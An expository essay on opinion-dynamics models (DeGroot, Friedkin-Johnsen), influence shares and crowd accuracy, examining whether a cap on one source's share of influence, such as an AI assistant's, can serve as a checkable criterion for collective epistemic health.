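# A cap on one source's share of network influence as a criterion for collective epistemic health

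## Influence shares, repeated averaging and what a specification needs

A line of work that began in sociology in the 1950s uses simple arithmetic to describe how people form many of their beliefs by listening to one another. Each person starts with an opinion and, in each round, moves part of the way towards the opinions they hear from others. After enough rounds, the group usually settles. A source's influence share is the weight that its starting opinion carries in the group's final average opinion. The shares in a group sum to 1, so a source with a share of 0.02 has a fiftieth of the total influence. An influence cap is a stated upper limit on any one source's share.

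An influence cap is relevant to AI because so many people now put their questions to the same few assistants. If one assistant answers the same questions for a large part of a population, much of what that population believes could trace back to it. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reports 1.2 billion weekly users, but a user count doesn't determine influence share. The share may be small if users ask mostly for help with code and letters, or discount what they read. It may be large if people who never open the assistant pick up its answers from friends. The count also doesn't show how similar the answers are from one user to the next. *Social Networks of LLM Agents* (2026), a paper on populations of language-model agents, also distinguishes the exposure that a network makes available from the influence that each source really has on another's beliefs.

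### The DeGroot model

The statistician Morris DeGroot published the standard model in 1974. The economists Golub and Jackson (2007) used it in *Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds* to study when a crowd reaches the truth through discussion.

The model starts from an influence matrix T, whose entry in row i, column j is the weight that person i gives to source j's current opinion. No weight is negative, and each row sums to 1, so any weight A gives to B is no longer available for C or for A's own earlier opinion. The matrix need not be symmetric, since a million people may listen to a broadcaster who listens to none of them. In each round, everyone replaces their opinion with the weighted average of the opinions they listen to. If p(t) is the list of opinions after round t, the whole model is p(t) = T p(t−1).

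Take three people who want to estimate the cost of a boiler repair in pounds.

| | Weight on A | Weight on B | Weight on C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| C | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

A starts with an estimate of 90, B with 100 and C with 130. In the first round, A moves to 0.5 × 90 + 0.25 × 100 + 0.25 × 130 = 102.5. B averages 90 and 100 to get 95, and C averages 90 and 130 to get 110. All three then average again, applying the same weights to the new estimates.

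| Round | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 90 | 100 | 130 |
| 1 | 102.5 | 95 | 110 |
| 2 | 102.5 | 98.75 | 106.25 |
| 3 | 102.5 | 100.63 | 104.38 |
| 4 | 102.5 | 101.56 | 103.44 |

From round 1 onwards, A stays at 102.5 and B and C each halve their distance from it every round, so the group settles there. That is about four pounds closer to A than the plain average of the starting estimates, 106.7, because A's influence share is 50% and B and C have 25% each (0.5 × 90 + 0.25 × 100 + 0.25 × 130 = 102.5). A reaches 102.5 in a single round only because A's own row of weights happens to match the shares. A share also measures how much the final estimate changes when a source's starting estimate changes. If A had started ten pounds higher, the group would have ended five pounds higher, and ten more pounds from C would have added two and a half.

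Nothing in the example makes A better informed than the other two. A's share comes entirely from the attention that A receives.

Opinions in a group do not always converge. For example, two people who each adopt the other's last opinion will swap opinions forever. Golub and Jackson take the condition for convergence from the theory of Markov chains, which are random processes that move step by step between states. If a chain of attention leads from every person to every other, opinions converge if and only if the lengths of the closed loops in the network have no common divisor greater than 1. It is enough for one person to give some weight to their own opinion, because that creates a loop of length 1. In the boiler example, all three people do this. If a source influences others but never changes its own opinion, no chain of attention leads from it to anyone else, so this condition does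 not apply and the source needs a separate measure.

Averaging has a decent justification in the first round, which Golub and Jackson repeat from DeMarzo, Vayanos and Zwiebel (2003). If everyone begins with an independent noisy estimate and the errors are normally distributed, the best update is a weighted average that favours the more precise sources. The problem starts in the second round, when B's estimate contains part of A's and A's contains part of B's, yet both go on averaging as though each opinion they heard were new information. People seem to have difficulty allowing for this repetition. Choi, Gale and Kariv found that subjects in three-person networks updated fairly well in some circumstances, but less well when they had to weigh repeated observations or indirect information of uncertain origin.

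The fixed weights are harder to defend. A population that noticed an assistant making repeated errors would presumably trust it less afterwards, but the weights in the DeGroot model can't change. Golub and Jackson concede that the model is rigid and offer it as a first approximation.

The averaging model can fail in a more basic way among language models. In *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models* (2026), researchers connected language models in a network, set their influence weights and characters through prompts, ran several rounds of discussion and scored every reply by sentiment analysis. The final opinions were largely insensitive to the starting ones. If a human population behaved that way, influence shares would lose their meaning, because no starting opinion would carry any particular weight in the outcome. The result covers only language models, and a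 sentiment score is a crude measure of opinion, but the finding is still a reason for caution about any network that includes AI agents.

### The balance equation

Running the rounds until they settle is one way to find the shares, and there is a shorter one. Suppose the clock starts one round late, so that the opinions after round 1 count as the starting opinions. The group must still end up in the same place. The shares therefore have to give the same answer on the round-1 opinions as on the original ones, and they do: 0.5 × 102.5 + 0.25 × 95 + 0.25 × 110 is again 102.5. For this to work whatever opinions people begin with, the shares have to satisfy a balance equation for every source j:

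share of j = the sum, over every person i, of (share of i) × (weight that i gives j)

or s = sT for short. A source's influence share equals the attention it receives, with each listener's attention counted in proportion to that listener's own share. For the boiler group this gives three lines:

- A's share = 0.5 × A's share + 0.5 × B's share + 0.5 × C's share
- B's share = 0.25 × A's share + 0.5 × B's share
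- C's share = 0.25 × A's share + 0.5 × C's share

The shares sum to 1, and the right-hand side of the first line is half that sum, so A's share is 0.5. In the second and third lines, B's and C's shares are each half of A's, or 0.25.

The influence shares form an eigenvector of the influence matrix. This makes them a form of eigenvector centrality, a family of measures sociologists use for social standing, in which a person has higher standing when people with high standing pay attention to them. Google's PageRank scores the importance of web pages using the same equation with a technical adjustment, replacing people with pages and attention with links.

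Direct attention (the weight a person gives straight to a source) can be a poor guide to influence, because influence also depends on who is listening. In the boiler group the two coincide, since the average weight on A, B and C is also 50%, 25% and 25%. They differ in one of the small networks in Golub and Jackson, where the first person splits their attention equally between the second and the third, the second listens only to the first, and the third listens only to the second. Of the three units of attention in the group, the second person receives 1.5, the first 1 and the third 0.5, but the influence shares are 40% for the first, 40% for the second and 20% for the third. The first person has as much influence as the second because the second, who receives the most attention, listens only to the first. An assistant with few users could gain influence in the same way if those users were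 journalists or teachers.

### Accuracy as the standard

A large share of influence is bad only by some standard for a population's beliefs. For an influence cap, that standard is accuracy. Collective epistemic health, in this narrow sense, is how close the population's beliefs are to the truth on questions that have a true answer.

Accuracy on a single question is partly luck. If the boiler repair really costs £100, A's outsized share helps, because the group's estimate of £102.50 is closer than the plain average of £106.70. If it costs £110, the group misses by £7.50 and the plain average by only £3.30. The group therefore has to be judged by its typical error over many questions. Golub and Jackson proved that a growing crowd gets arbitrarily close to the truth if and only if its largest influence share shrinks towards zero, provided the starting opinions are independent and right on average.

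Philosophers use "epistemic health" more broadly. *Epistemic health, epistemic immunity and epistemic inoculation* defines it as a measure of how well a person, community or nation functions with regard to a range of epistemic goods, including true belief and reliable inference. By that standard, the narrow definition leaves out at least three things that many people would want to protect.

The definition ignores diversity of views. The boiler group ends in complete agreement, so if the repair does cost £102.50, the group scores perfectly even though no one in it still holds a different view. The definition also ignores independence of judgement. B may hold a true belief only because A passed it on, and a measure of accuracy counts that belief the same as one B worked out alone. Nor does the definition include the ability to correct errors. A population may be right today and still have no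 habit of noticing when it is wrong. The same paper uses the term "epistemic immunity" for a robust resistance to certain kinds of epistemic activity, such as questioning particular ideas, and a population could be both accurate and immune to questioning.

These are real losses, and a population could stay under a cap while all three declined. The narrow definition is practical because an outsider can score accuracy wherever the truth eventually comes out, and the theorem is about accuracy. Someone who cares mainly about diversity of views would need a different argument for limiting influence shares, and perhaps a different limit.

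### The parts of a checkable specification

A specification is a requirement precise enough that a procedure can decide whether a system meets it. "The assistant must not dominate public opinion" does not qualify, because two inspectors could study the same assistant and reach opposite verdicts without either making a mistake. To qualify, the requirement needs a model of who belongs to the population, who listens to whom and how opinions change. It also needs a quantity that someone can measure within that model, a threshold for that quantity, and a procedure that takes the measurements and returns yes or no.

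The boiler group can serve as a trial. The model is the DeGroot model with the influence matrix above, the quantity is the largest influence share, and the threshold is 40%, chosen arbitrarily. The procedure is to solve the balance equation for the shares and compare the largest with the threshold. A has 50%, so the group exceeds the cap.

If B and C each cut the weight they give A from 0.5 to 0.25 and keep the remaining 0.75 for their own opinions, the balance equation gives each person a third of the influence. The group then settles at the plain average of 106.7, and the answer changes to yes. B and C halved the weight they give A, but A's share fell only by a third, from 50% to 33%, so an inspector cannot assume that a given cut in weight produces an equal cut in influence.

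The trial is easy because the matrix is given. Nobody has one for a population of a billion users, and the model would also have to include the AI system itself. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (2026) extends the DeGroot model with an AI aggregator, a system that forms its output from the population's current beliefs and feeds it back to them. Because the aggregator's output consists partly of everyone else's opinions, it is not obvious what its own starting opinion is.

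*GenAI as an 'Invisible Hand' in Opinion Dynamics* (2026), a simulation study, found that a language model's influence on group opinion depends on how it responds to users, what it knows about them, and the social environment in which they use it. If that holds outside the simulation, an inspector cannot measure an influence share by examining the system alone. The same assistant might meet a cap in one country and break it in another where people talk to each other less. A developer can change the product but has little control over its users' social environment, so a cap would hold the developer to a number it only partly controls.

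A procedure can also give a clear yes when its model is wrong. If people do not average with fixed weights, the balance equation still yields an influence share to compare with the threshold, but that share no longer describes what those people will come to believe.

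## Why a crowd's accuracy depends on its largest influence share

### The theorem and its proof

Averaging helps because errors cancel. If one person guesses £20 too high and another £20 too low, their average is right, and among thousands of people most individual mistakes cancel in the same way. A mistake that carries a lot of weight does not cancel, however large the crowd, and Golub and Jackson stated this as an exact condition.

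In the model, a signal is a person's starting estimate of the true value, μ. Signals are independent and correct on average, and each has a variance (its average squared distance from μ) above some fixed positive floor, so nobody starts with near-perfect information. All signals lie between 0 and 1, which rules out the heavy-tailed estimates found in experiments on crowds, where a few people guess far too high. Otherwise, signals can differ from person to person in any way.

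Golub and Jackson's theorem concerns a sequence of ever larger networks, in each of which opinions settle. The sequence is a wise crowd if, for any margin of error, the chance that somebody's final opinion misses μ by more than that margin falls to zero as the networks grow. This happens if and only if the largest influence share also falls to zero. Delegated voting, in which people hand their votes to others, has a similar condition: the number of votes any one person collects must grow more slowly than the electorate.

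Because each signal is correct on average, the final opinion is too, and only its variance can cause trouble. For independent signals, that variance is

(share of 1)² × (variance of 1's signal) + (share of 2)² × (variance of 2's signal) + …

As the largest share, s₁, shrinks towards zero, so does the chance that the final opinion misses μ by more than any fixed margin ε. Every share is at most s₁, so its square is at most s₁ times the share itself. The shares sum to 1, so their squares sum to at most s₁. A signal between 0 and 1 cannot have a variance above 1, so the variance of the final opinion is also at most s₁. By Chebyshev's inequality, the chance of missing μ by more than ε is therefore at most s₁/ε². If the largest share is 0.0001 and the margin is 0.1, that chance is at most 1%.

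Suppose instead that the largest share stays at 5% or more however big the network becomes. That person's term contributes at least 0.05² times the floor on signal variance, and no other term can be negative. The variance of the final opinion therefore never falls below a fixed amount, so if signals have a limited range, the opinion cannot converge to μ. Only this half of the proof needs the floor. Without it, a source with a perfect estimate could hold all the influence and the crowd would still be right.

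### The error in a population of fixed size

The theorem doesn't apply directly to a real population, which has a single size and could be an early member of either a wise or an unwise sequence. But the arithmetic in the proof works at every size. If all signals have the same variance, the expected squared error of the final opinion is that variance times the sum of the squared influence shares.

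The sum of squared shares is at least the square of the largest share, since that square is one of its terms, and at most the largest share itself, by the step used in the proof. So if every share is at most c, the squared error lies between the squared largest share and c. The square root gives the crowd's typical error, which can be compared with that of one person working alone. If shares are capped at 1% and somebody is at the cap, the crowd's typical error is between 1% and 10% of an individual's.

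*Naive Learning with Uninformed Agents* (Banerjee, Breza and colleagues, 2019) expresses the same quantity as an effective number of signals, which is how many independent signals, averaged equally, would be as accurate as the crowd. When the signals have equal variances, this number is 1 divided by the sum of the squared shares. The boiler group's shares are 50%, 25% and 25%, and their squares sum to 0.375, so the three people together are as accurate as about 2.7 equally weighted signals.

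| Distribution of influence | Sum of squared shares | Effective number of signals | Typical error, as a share of one person's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 people with equal shares | 0.0001 | 10,000 | 1% |
| One source at 5%, 10,000 others sharing the rest equally | 0.0026 | 386 | 5.1% |
| One source at 5%, 1,000,000 others sharing the rest equally | 0.0025 | 400 | 5.0% |
| 20 sources at 5% each, nobody else with any influence | 0.05 | 20 | 22.4% |

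The second and third rows show why a fixed cap leaves an error that does not vanish as the crowd grows. A hundredfold increase in population would cut an equal crowd's error from 1% to 0.1% of a typical person's error, but if one source held 5% of the influence, the error would barely fall. The remaining error may be too small to matter. If people typically misjudge the cost of a boiler repair by £30, 5% of that is £1.50, which few would notice.

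The last row is more worrying because every source is within a 5% cap, yet the crowd is no more accurate than 20 people. To guarantee a typical error of at most 5%, the cap on each share would have to be 0.25%, twenty times stricter.

A cap on only one source guarantees even less. An assistant could meet a 5% cap exactly while one broadcaster held the other 95% of influence. The population's typical error would then be 95% of an individual's, so its size would have improved its accuracy very little. Limiting the sum of squared shares would control the error, at least if signals are equally good, but an inspector would need to know everybody's share.

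### Networks that concentrate influence

In one special case, we can tell whether a network is risky by counting links, without solving for the influence shares. If all links are mutual and everyone gives equal weight to each person they are linked to, a person's influence share is their number of links divided by the sum of everyone's links. Golub and Jackson show that such a crowd is wise if and only if the largest number of links becomes a vanishing fraction of that sum as the crowd grows.

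If a hub is linked to each of n ordinary people, and each of them also has nine links to other ordinary people, then the hub has n links and the others have ten each, or 10n in total. The hub's share is therefore 1/11, or about 9%, for any n.

The equal weights matter here. Cheng, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Degree-Weighted DeGroot Learning*, let people give more weight to better-connected neighbours and found that a strong enough preference for popular neighbours can make a wise society unwise. In the hub network, if people weight each neighbour in proportion to that neighbour's number of links, the hub's share rises from 9% to nearly 50% in a large population, even though the links are unchanged.

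Most media, and presumably most AI systems, do not have mutual links with their audience. Golub and Jackson's example of a leader with many followers is closer to their situation. Each follower puts weight a on the leader's opinion and the rest on their own, while the leader spreads a total weight b evenly over the followers' opinions and puts the rest on its own. The leader's influence share is a/(a + b), regardless of the number of followers. If a and b are both 1%, the leader has half of all the influence. If the leader listens more, so that b is 10%, the share falls to 9%. As b shrinks towards zero, the share rises towards 100%.

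A large audience can also guarantee influence. Golub and Jackson call a group prominent if, after some number of rounds, everyone outside it gives it at least weight π, directly or through other people. By the balance equation, the group's combined share S is at least π times the share of everyone outside, which is 1 − S, so S ≥ π/(1 + π). If everybody gives an assistant at least 10% of their weight, its share is at least 9%, whatever the size of the population. The crowd cannot be wise if, as the population grows, a group stays small while its π stays above a fixed positive level.

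This is only a floor, so a low π after one round does not imply a low share, as the leader with 1% of each follower's attention shows. Prominence can also take very many rounds to appear. Golub and Jackson describe a line of people who each give most of their weight to the person before them and the rest to the person after. The first person gives most of theirs to themselves. If "most" is 90%, the first person ends up with 89% of the influence in a long line, though only one other person listens to them directly.

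Golub and Jackson give two conditions that together guarantee a wise crowd from the pattern of weights alone, though neither is enough by itself. Balance requires that no small group receives more than some fixed multiple of the weight it gives out. A group is small if it is below a size limit that may grow slowly with the population but must eventually pass any given number. The leader with a million followers fails this condition, receiving 10,000 units of attention in total and giving out 0.01. Out-dispersion requires that any group of at least a certain size, if it stops growing as the population grows, gives some minimum weight to any set of people that makes up nearly the whole society. The line is balanced but fails out-dispersion because everyone in it listens only to their neighbours.

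Both conditions are of limited use for a cap because they are sufficient but not necessary, so a crowd that fails them may still be wise. Suppose a million followers each give a leader 0.1% of their weight, and the leader gives half of its own weight back to them. The leader receives 2,000 times as much weight as it gives, yet its share of influence is only 0.2%. If the weight each follower gave the leader kept shrinking toward zero as the number of followers grew, the crowd would be wise without ever being balanced. Golub and Jackson also concede that their conditions can be hard to check. An inspector would do better to estimate the largest influence share directly.

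### Errors that everyone shares

The calculations so far rely on independent signals that are correct on average. Suppose everyone remembers boiler prices from before a recent rise, so their initial estimates are £15 too low on average. Because the influence shares sum to 1, the final opinion is also £15 too low on average, whether one person holds all the influence or everyone holds the same amount. Spreading influence more evenly reduces only the errors that differ from person to person.

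Milder overlap between people's errors does nearly as much damage. If the errors of any two people have correlation ρ, the crowd's squared error, in units of the signal variance, becomes ρ + (1 − ρ) × (sum of squared shares). With a correlation of 0.1, the typical error of 10,000 people with equal influence is 31.6% of an individual's. Giving one source 5% of the influence raises it to 32.0%. A cap makes little difference here because the shared part of the error is much larger than the part the cap controls.

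An AI system could cause such an overlap without having a large influence share. Suppose many people ask an assistant about boilers before they talk to one another, and it gives them all the same wrong figure. If the model starts when people begin talking to one another, the error counts as part of each person's own starting opinion. The assistant's computed share could then be tiny, and an inspector would have to start the model before the first question to trace the error to the assistant.

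A large share of influence is harmful only in proportion to how wrong the source tends to be. If a source's typical error is a tenth of an ordinary person's and it has a 5% share among 10,000 others, the crowd's typical error is 1.07% of an individual's, compared with 1% if everyone had equal influence. A cap set without regard to accuracy would limit a reliable source as much as a careless one.

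### When few people start with a view

On many topics, most people begin with no opinion. They may not know that a product exists, for example, until somebody mentions it. Banerjee and colleagues adapt the DeGroot model to this case. People without an opinion are left out of their neighbours' averages. When they first hear from people who have one, they adopt the average of what they hear. A few people, the seeds, start with signals, which spread outwards and are averaged wherever they meet.

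A seed's influence share is then roughly the share of the network that hears from it first, with better-connected people counting for more. Suppose 100 people stand in a circle, each talking to the person on either side, with three seeds at positions 0, 5 and 10. The middle seed is the first to reach only about five people, and the other two split the remaining 95 or so. The shares are about 5%, 47.5% and 47.5%, which makes the three signals worth about 2.2 equally weighted ones. Everyone in the circle has the same number of connections, so the middle seed has less influence only because the other two sit close on either side of it.

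Banerjee and colleagues show that the loss can be close to total. Their network has a small branching tree in the middle, joined by spokes to a very large ring of people. Nobody has more than three links, so the network passes Golub and Jackson's test on numbers of links, and the crowd would be wise if everybody started with a signal. But with only a few seeds, one of them almost certainly ends up with nearly all the influence. When the tree is 20 levels deep, the ring holds about 10 billion people, neighbouring spokes are about 3,300 people apart, and an opinion crosses the tree in about 40 steps. The opinion of the seed closest to a spoke therefore usually spreads through the tree and out along all the other spokes long before the next seed's opinion reaches a spoke.

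The loss seems to be much smaller in real networks. Banerjee, Breza and colleagues (2021) simulated the process on maps of who asks whom for advice in 75 villages in the Indian state of Karnataka. On average, the effective number of signals was 22.4% lower than the number of seeds, and 34.4% lower when the seeds were clustered in a few parts of the village. The maps came from real surveys, but the opinions were simulated, so the figures depend on villagers really averaging in this way. They are also weak evidence about national populations, where the distances between people are longer and a few outlets can reach everyone.

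Even without such loss, a small number of seeds limits the crowd's accuracy. If 100 people in a million have seen a new product, there are only 100 signals to average, so the best possible average has a typical error of 10% of an individual's. An AI system that answers questions on almost any topic would usually count as a seed, and on a new topic it may be the first source many people hear from. Its influence could then be far larger than the balance equation suggests, so it could exceed a cap on new topics even if it stays within the cap on familiar ones.

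### When people learn in a single pass

Golub and Jackson judge a crowd by the opinions it eventually reaches, however many rounds that takes, and they show that speed and accuracy aren't necessarily connected. If everyone listens to only one person, the crowd agrees after one round but is unwise. If everyone keeps 99.9% of their weight for their own opinion and spreads the rest evenly, the crowd is wise but needs about 700 rounds to halve its disagreements, and the truth may have changed by then.

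People make many decisions, such as choosing a phone or a medical treatment, only once and after seeing what others chose. Dasaratha and He (2017), in *Network Structure and Naive Sequential Learning*, study people who act one after another, each with a private signal about which of two states of the world is true. Each person sees what some earlier people did and wrongly assumes that they all acted on private information alone.

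The mistake causes early signals to be counted repeatedly. Dasaratha and He measure belief on a log-odds scale, on which independent pieces of evidence add up. Suppose the first four people receive signals a, b, c and d, and each person sees the beliefs of everyone before them. The first person's belief is a, and the second person's is a + b. The third adds both of these to c and gets 2a + b + c. The fourth adds all three earlier beliefs to d and gets 4a + 2b + c + d. From the second person onwards, the first signal always makes up half of the total weight. For later people, the second signal makes up a quarter and the third an eighth.

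The sum of squared shares in this queue tends to a third, so as the queue grows, its accuracy approaches that of three people pooling their signals. In Dasaratha and He's baseline case, a person acting alone picks the wrong state 16% of the time. Late arrivals in the queue pick the wrong state about 4% of the time, and they are almost certain that they are right.

Dasaratha and He define a person's influence as the fraction of network paths traced back from a late arrival that end at that person. Society learns the truth if and only if each person's influence on late arrivals fades to zero, provided the network is connected enough that paths from late arrivals lead back to early ones. This is the Golub–Jackson condition with a different measure of influence. Most natural networks violate it because early movers are so widely observed.

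Density also matters in the queue, because each extra link is another chance to count the same signal twice. In the DeGroot model, by contrast, adding links evenly across a large network leaves its accuracy unchanged. If people in the queue give each predecessor a weight of 0.25 rather than 1, the first person's share of influence drops from 50% to 20%, and the crowd becomes as accurate as an average of nine independent signals instead of three.

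Dasaratha and He tested how network density affects accuracy with 260 groups of 40 people, who guessed one after another which of two states was true. Each person had a 25% chance of seeing any given predecessor's guess in half of the groups, and a 75% chance in the other half. Among the last eight people in each group, seeing others' guesses improved accuracy by 12.6% in the sparse groups and 5.7% in the dense ones, compared with people who saw none (p = 0.024). Fully rational people would have done about as well or better in the dense groups, so the result supports the idea that people double-count repeated information. Over all 40 people, density made no significant difference, because early guessers in the dense groups gained from the extra information before the repetition built up.

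An influence cap has a weakness because the influence matrix doesn't record the order in which sources speak. An assistant that answers within seconds of an event would often be among the first. Even if people who join later give it no more weight than they give a friend, its first answer could reach them many times through everyone who heard it before them.

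## Choosing the measure for sources that do not change their minds

Once a developer freezes a language model's weights, nothing that users type changes them, so the model keeps drawing on the same stored information whatever its users have since concluded. In the DeGroot model, such a system is a stubborn source, one that influences others and never changes its own opinion. An AI system that keeps learning from the population is a different case. The measure used in the previous sections does not work for stubborn sources.

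### Why the DeGroot share is always 100%

Suppose everyone gives a stubborn source 5% of their weight and spreads the other 95% evenly over other people. In each round, the gap between the average opinion and the source's opinion shrinks by 5%. About half of it remains after 14 rounds and 1% after 90. If people gave the source only 0.1% of their weight, the gap would close far more slowly, but opinions would still converge to the source's. In the balance equation, the people's combined share must equal 95% of itself, so it is zero and the source's influence share is 100%.

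Amir, Arieli and colleagues (2021) prove in *Granular DeGroot Dynamics* that in any finite connected network with one stubborn agent, everybody's opinion converges to that agent's.

A DeGroot cap is useless for a model with frozen weights, because the model exceeds even a 99% cap as soon as anyone in a connected population gives it any attention. Its share is also the same whether people consult it about everything or a few people glance at it once a year, so the share doesn't measure anything an inspector would care about.

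Adding a second stubborn source doesn't help much. If everyone gives an assistant 5% of their weight and an equally immovable columnist 1%, opinions settle at 83% of the assistant's view plus 17% of the columnist's, and everybody else's starting opinion still has no effect. Even without a stubborn source, a small influence that never stops can determine the long-run outcome in the DeGroot model. Amir and colleagues show that one person who slightly misperceives their neighbours' opinions in every round can move the consensus to any value.

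### The Friedkin–Johnsen model and social power

People do not usually forget what they thought before a conversation began. The Friedkin–Johnsen model, named after the sociologist Noah Friedkin and the mathematician Eugene Johnsen, adds that memory to the DeGroot model. Each person has a susceptibility, a number from 0 to 1 for how far they yield to others. A person i with susceptibility aᵢ updates as follows:

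new opinion of i = aᵢ × (weighted average of the opinions i listens to) + (1 − aᵢ) × (i's starting opinion)

With a susceptibility of 1 for everyone, this is the DeGroot model again. A stubborn source has a susceptibility of 0.

Let W be the influence matrix (T in the DeGroot model), A the table with the susceptibilities on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and I the table with ones on its diagonal. The update for the whole population is then p(t) = AWp(t−1) + (I − A)p(0). Once opinions have settled, another round changes nothing, so the final opinions p satisfy p = AWp + (I − A)p(0). Collecting the terms in p on one side and solving gives

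p = Vp(0), where V = (I − AW)⁻¹(I − A)

The entry in row i, column j of V is the weight that j's starting opinion carries in i's final opinion. Each row sums to 1. The average of column j is therefore the weight of j's starting opinion in the group's average final opinion, or j's social power.

The inverse exists if and only if every group that listens only to its own members includes someone with a susceptibility below 1 (Tian, Sheng and colleagues, 2026, *Susceptibility optimization for wisdom of crowds*).

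If the three people with the boiler keep their old weights but now have a susceptibility of 0.5 each, V looks like this:

| | A's starting estimate | B's starting estimate | C's starting estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight in A's final estimate | 75% | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| Weight in B's final estimate | 25% | 70.8% | 4.2% |
| Weight in C's final estimate | 25% | 4.2% | 70.8% |
| Social power (column average) | 41.7% | 29.2% | 29.2% |

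A started at £90, B at £100 and C at £130. They now end at £96.25, £98.75 and £118.75, whereas the DeGroot model brought all three to £102.50. A's share of the average falls from 50% to 42% because B and C keep more of their initial views.

Tian, Wang and Bullo (2022) show in *How Social Influence Affects the Wisdom of Crowds in Influence Networks* that the earlier variance formula still holds for the average final opinion in this model, under the same assumptions about starting opinions. The formula does not cover individual opinions. In a huge population with a susceptibility of 0.8, no stubborn source and attention spread evenly, the average final opinion matches the truth, but each person keeps a fifth of their own starting error. A cap on social power therefore protects the average belief, but individuals can still be wrong.

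Social power is also hard to compute. In *Dynamical models for distributed social power perception in Friedkin-Johnsen influence networks*, Tian, Fontan and colleagues (2025) point out that computing even one person's power normally requires every weight and every susceptibility in the population. They prove that people could each compute their own power by repeatedly combining estimates from those who listen to them, provided they know how susceptible each listener is and how much weight that listener gives them. A company with a billion users does not know these susceptibilities or weights. A cruder bound can be computed without a map of the network. One simplified case gives a good sense of the numbers.

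### One stubborn source with a large audience

Let everyone have susceptibility a, give direct attention b to a stubborn source, and listen evenly to other people with the remaining 1 − b. Write s for the source's opinion, m₀ for the average starting opinion of the people and m for their average final opinion. Averaging the update rule over everyone gives

m = a × [b × s + (1 − b) × m] + (1 − a) × m₀

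Solving for m, the weight on s is

source's share of the average human opinion = ab / (1 − a + ab)

| Susceptibility a | Share if b = 1% | Share if b = 5% | Share if b = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.0% | 4.8% | 16.7% |
| 0.8 | 3.8% | 16.7% | 44.4% |
| 0.9 | 8.3% | 31.0% | 64.3% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

At a susceptibility of about 0.5, the source's influence roughly equals its direct attention. At lower susceptibility, its influence is smaller than its attention, and at higher susceptibility, 5% of attention can give it 17% or 31% of influence.

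*Wiser than the Wisest of Crowds* (Ristache, Spaeh and Tsourakakis, 2024) describes the Friedkin–Johnsen model as a random walk, which explains the multiplication. The walk starts at a random person and traces where their final opinion came from. With a = 0.9 and b = 5%, it has a 10% chance of stopping at that person's own starting opinion, a 4.5% chance of reaching the source, and an 85.5% chance of moving to somebody else, where the same three things can happen again. It passes through about seven people on average, and each gives it another chance to reach the source. The odds of ending at the source rather than at someone's starting opinion are 4.5 to 10, so the walk ends at the source 31% of the time. Direct attention to the source accounts for 4.5 points of that, and the other 26.5 come through other people.

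When a is 0.5, the trail passes through only about two people before it ends, usually at somebody's starting opinion. As a approaches 1, the trail almost always ends at the source, so the source's share approaches 100% however small b is.

The source's share rises steeply as susceptibility a approaches 1, which is a practical problem. Increasing a from 0.9 to 0.95 raises the share from 31% to 49%, so a small error in estimating a could easily change whether a system passes. To keep its share to 5% when a is 0.9, the source could have only about 0.6% of people's direct attention.

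The formula assumes that everyone has the same susceptibility, but it still holds in a large population where susceptibility varies independently of how much attention people give the source, with the average susceptibility in place of a. *Probabilistic analysis of agent-based opinion formation models* reports something similar for Friedkin–Johnsen simulations more generally, where the overall pattern of opinions depended mainly on average susceptibility. If the most susceptible people also use the assistant most, its share goes up a little. Suppose half the population has a susceptibility of 0.9 and gives the assistant 10% of its attention, and the other half has a susceptibility of 0.7 and gives it none. The assistant's share is then 18.4%, compared with 16.7% for a uniform population with the same averages.

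The assumption that everyone listens to the source equally matters more. Suppose that only journalists, a negligible part of the population, use an assistant. They give it 30% of their attention, everyone else gives journalists 30%, and both groups spread the rest evenly over the general public. If everyone has a susceptibility of 0.8, the assistant accounts for about 19% of the average opinion, although almost nobody listens to it directly. The simple formula, applied to average direct attention, would put its share near zero.

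### What group experiments found

In *A Theory of the Evolution of Social Power* (2016), Friedkin, Jia and Bullo tested the model on 30 groups of four students. Each group discussed 15 dilemmas about how confident one should be of success before choosing a risky option with a high payoff over a safer one. Students privately wrote down an opinion from 0 to 100, talked until opinions settled, and recorded their final opinions. They then divided 100 points among the group, themselves included, to show how much each member had influenced them. The points became the influence matrix, and a student's susceptibility was 1 minus the share of points they gave themselves.

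Without further fitting, the predicted final opinions correlated at 0.87 with the observed ones. Final opinions tend to resemble starting opinions anyway, so the correlation for changes of opinion, 0.81, is more informative. Both are high for social data, but they warrant some caution because students reported the weights after the discussion, when they already knew whose opinion had prevailed. The students also moved somewhat further from their starting opinions than their reported weights implied.

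The outcomes fit the model less neatly. About 37% of the discussions ended in disagreement, which the DeGroot model can't produce in a connected group whose opinions settle. But the other 63% ended in exact agreement, which the Friedkin–Johnsen model produces only in special cases when people start with different opinions. Perhaps the students rounded off their last differences to finish the task.

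The average self-weight was about 0.64, which puts the average susceptibility at about 0.36. At that level, a source with 5% direct attention would have a share of only 2.7%, so its share would be smaller than its direct attention, not larger as in the table. It would be rash to apply this figure to a population that uses AI systems, because the students were arguing face to face about questions of judgement with no correct answer, and people may yield far more to an assistant on a matter of fact that they know little about. *Social Interactions for Sustainable Food Choices* applies the model to a simulated UK population in which one outside influence, such as a government, is connected to everybody, but a simulation cannot show that the model holds at that scale.

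Susceptibility also changed during the experiment, as students whose opinions had carried more weight on earlier dilemmas gave themselves more weight on later ones. By the tenth dilemma, the fitted relation implies that a student with an average past share of 35% would have a self-weight about 0.14 higher than one with 25%. Friedkin and colleagues' theory predicts that this feedback pushes a stable group towards one dominant member who is closed to influence, while everyone else becomes open to it. If something similar happened between people and an AI assistant, the assistant's share could grow with no change to the product or to the attention it gets. This is a guess, since the experiment involved only people.

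Changing how susceptible a few people are to influence can have large effects. Ristache and colleagues simulated the model on a network of Twitter users discussing the war in Ukraine and had an algorithm change the susceptibility of 50 of them. Depending on which users it chose and how susceptible it made them, the crowd's squared error rose by up to 208% or fell by up to 51%. They measured error as distance from the average starting opinion, which they assumed was right on average, so the figures don't show how far anyone was from the facts about the war.

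### Whose opinions count, and when

Two inspectors who agree on every weight can still report different shares, for example if only one of them includes the source itself in the average. In a group of four people with a susceptibility of 0.5 and a stubborn source that gets 5% of their attention, the source's share of the people's average opinion is 4.8%. If the source counts as a fifth member, its share rises to 23.8%, because the source alone determines its own final opinion.

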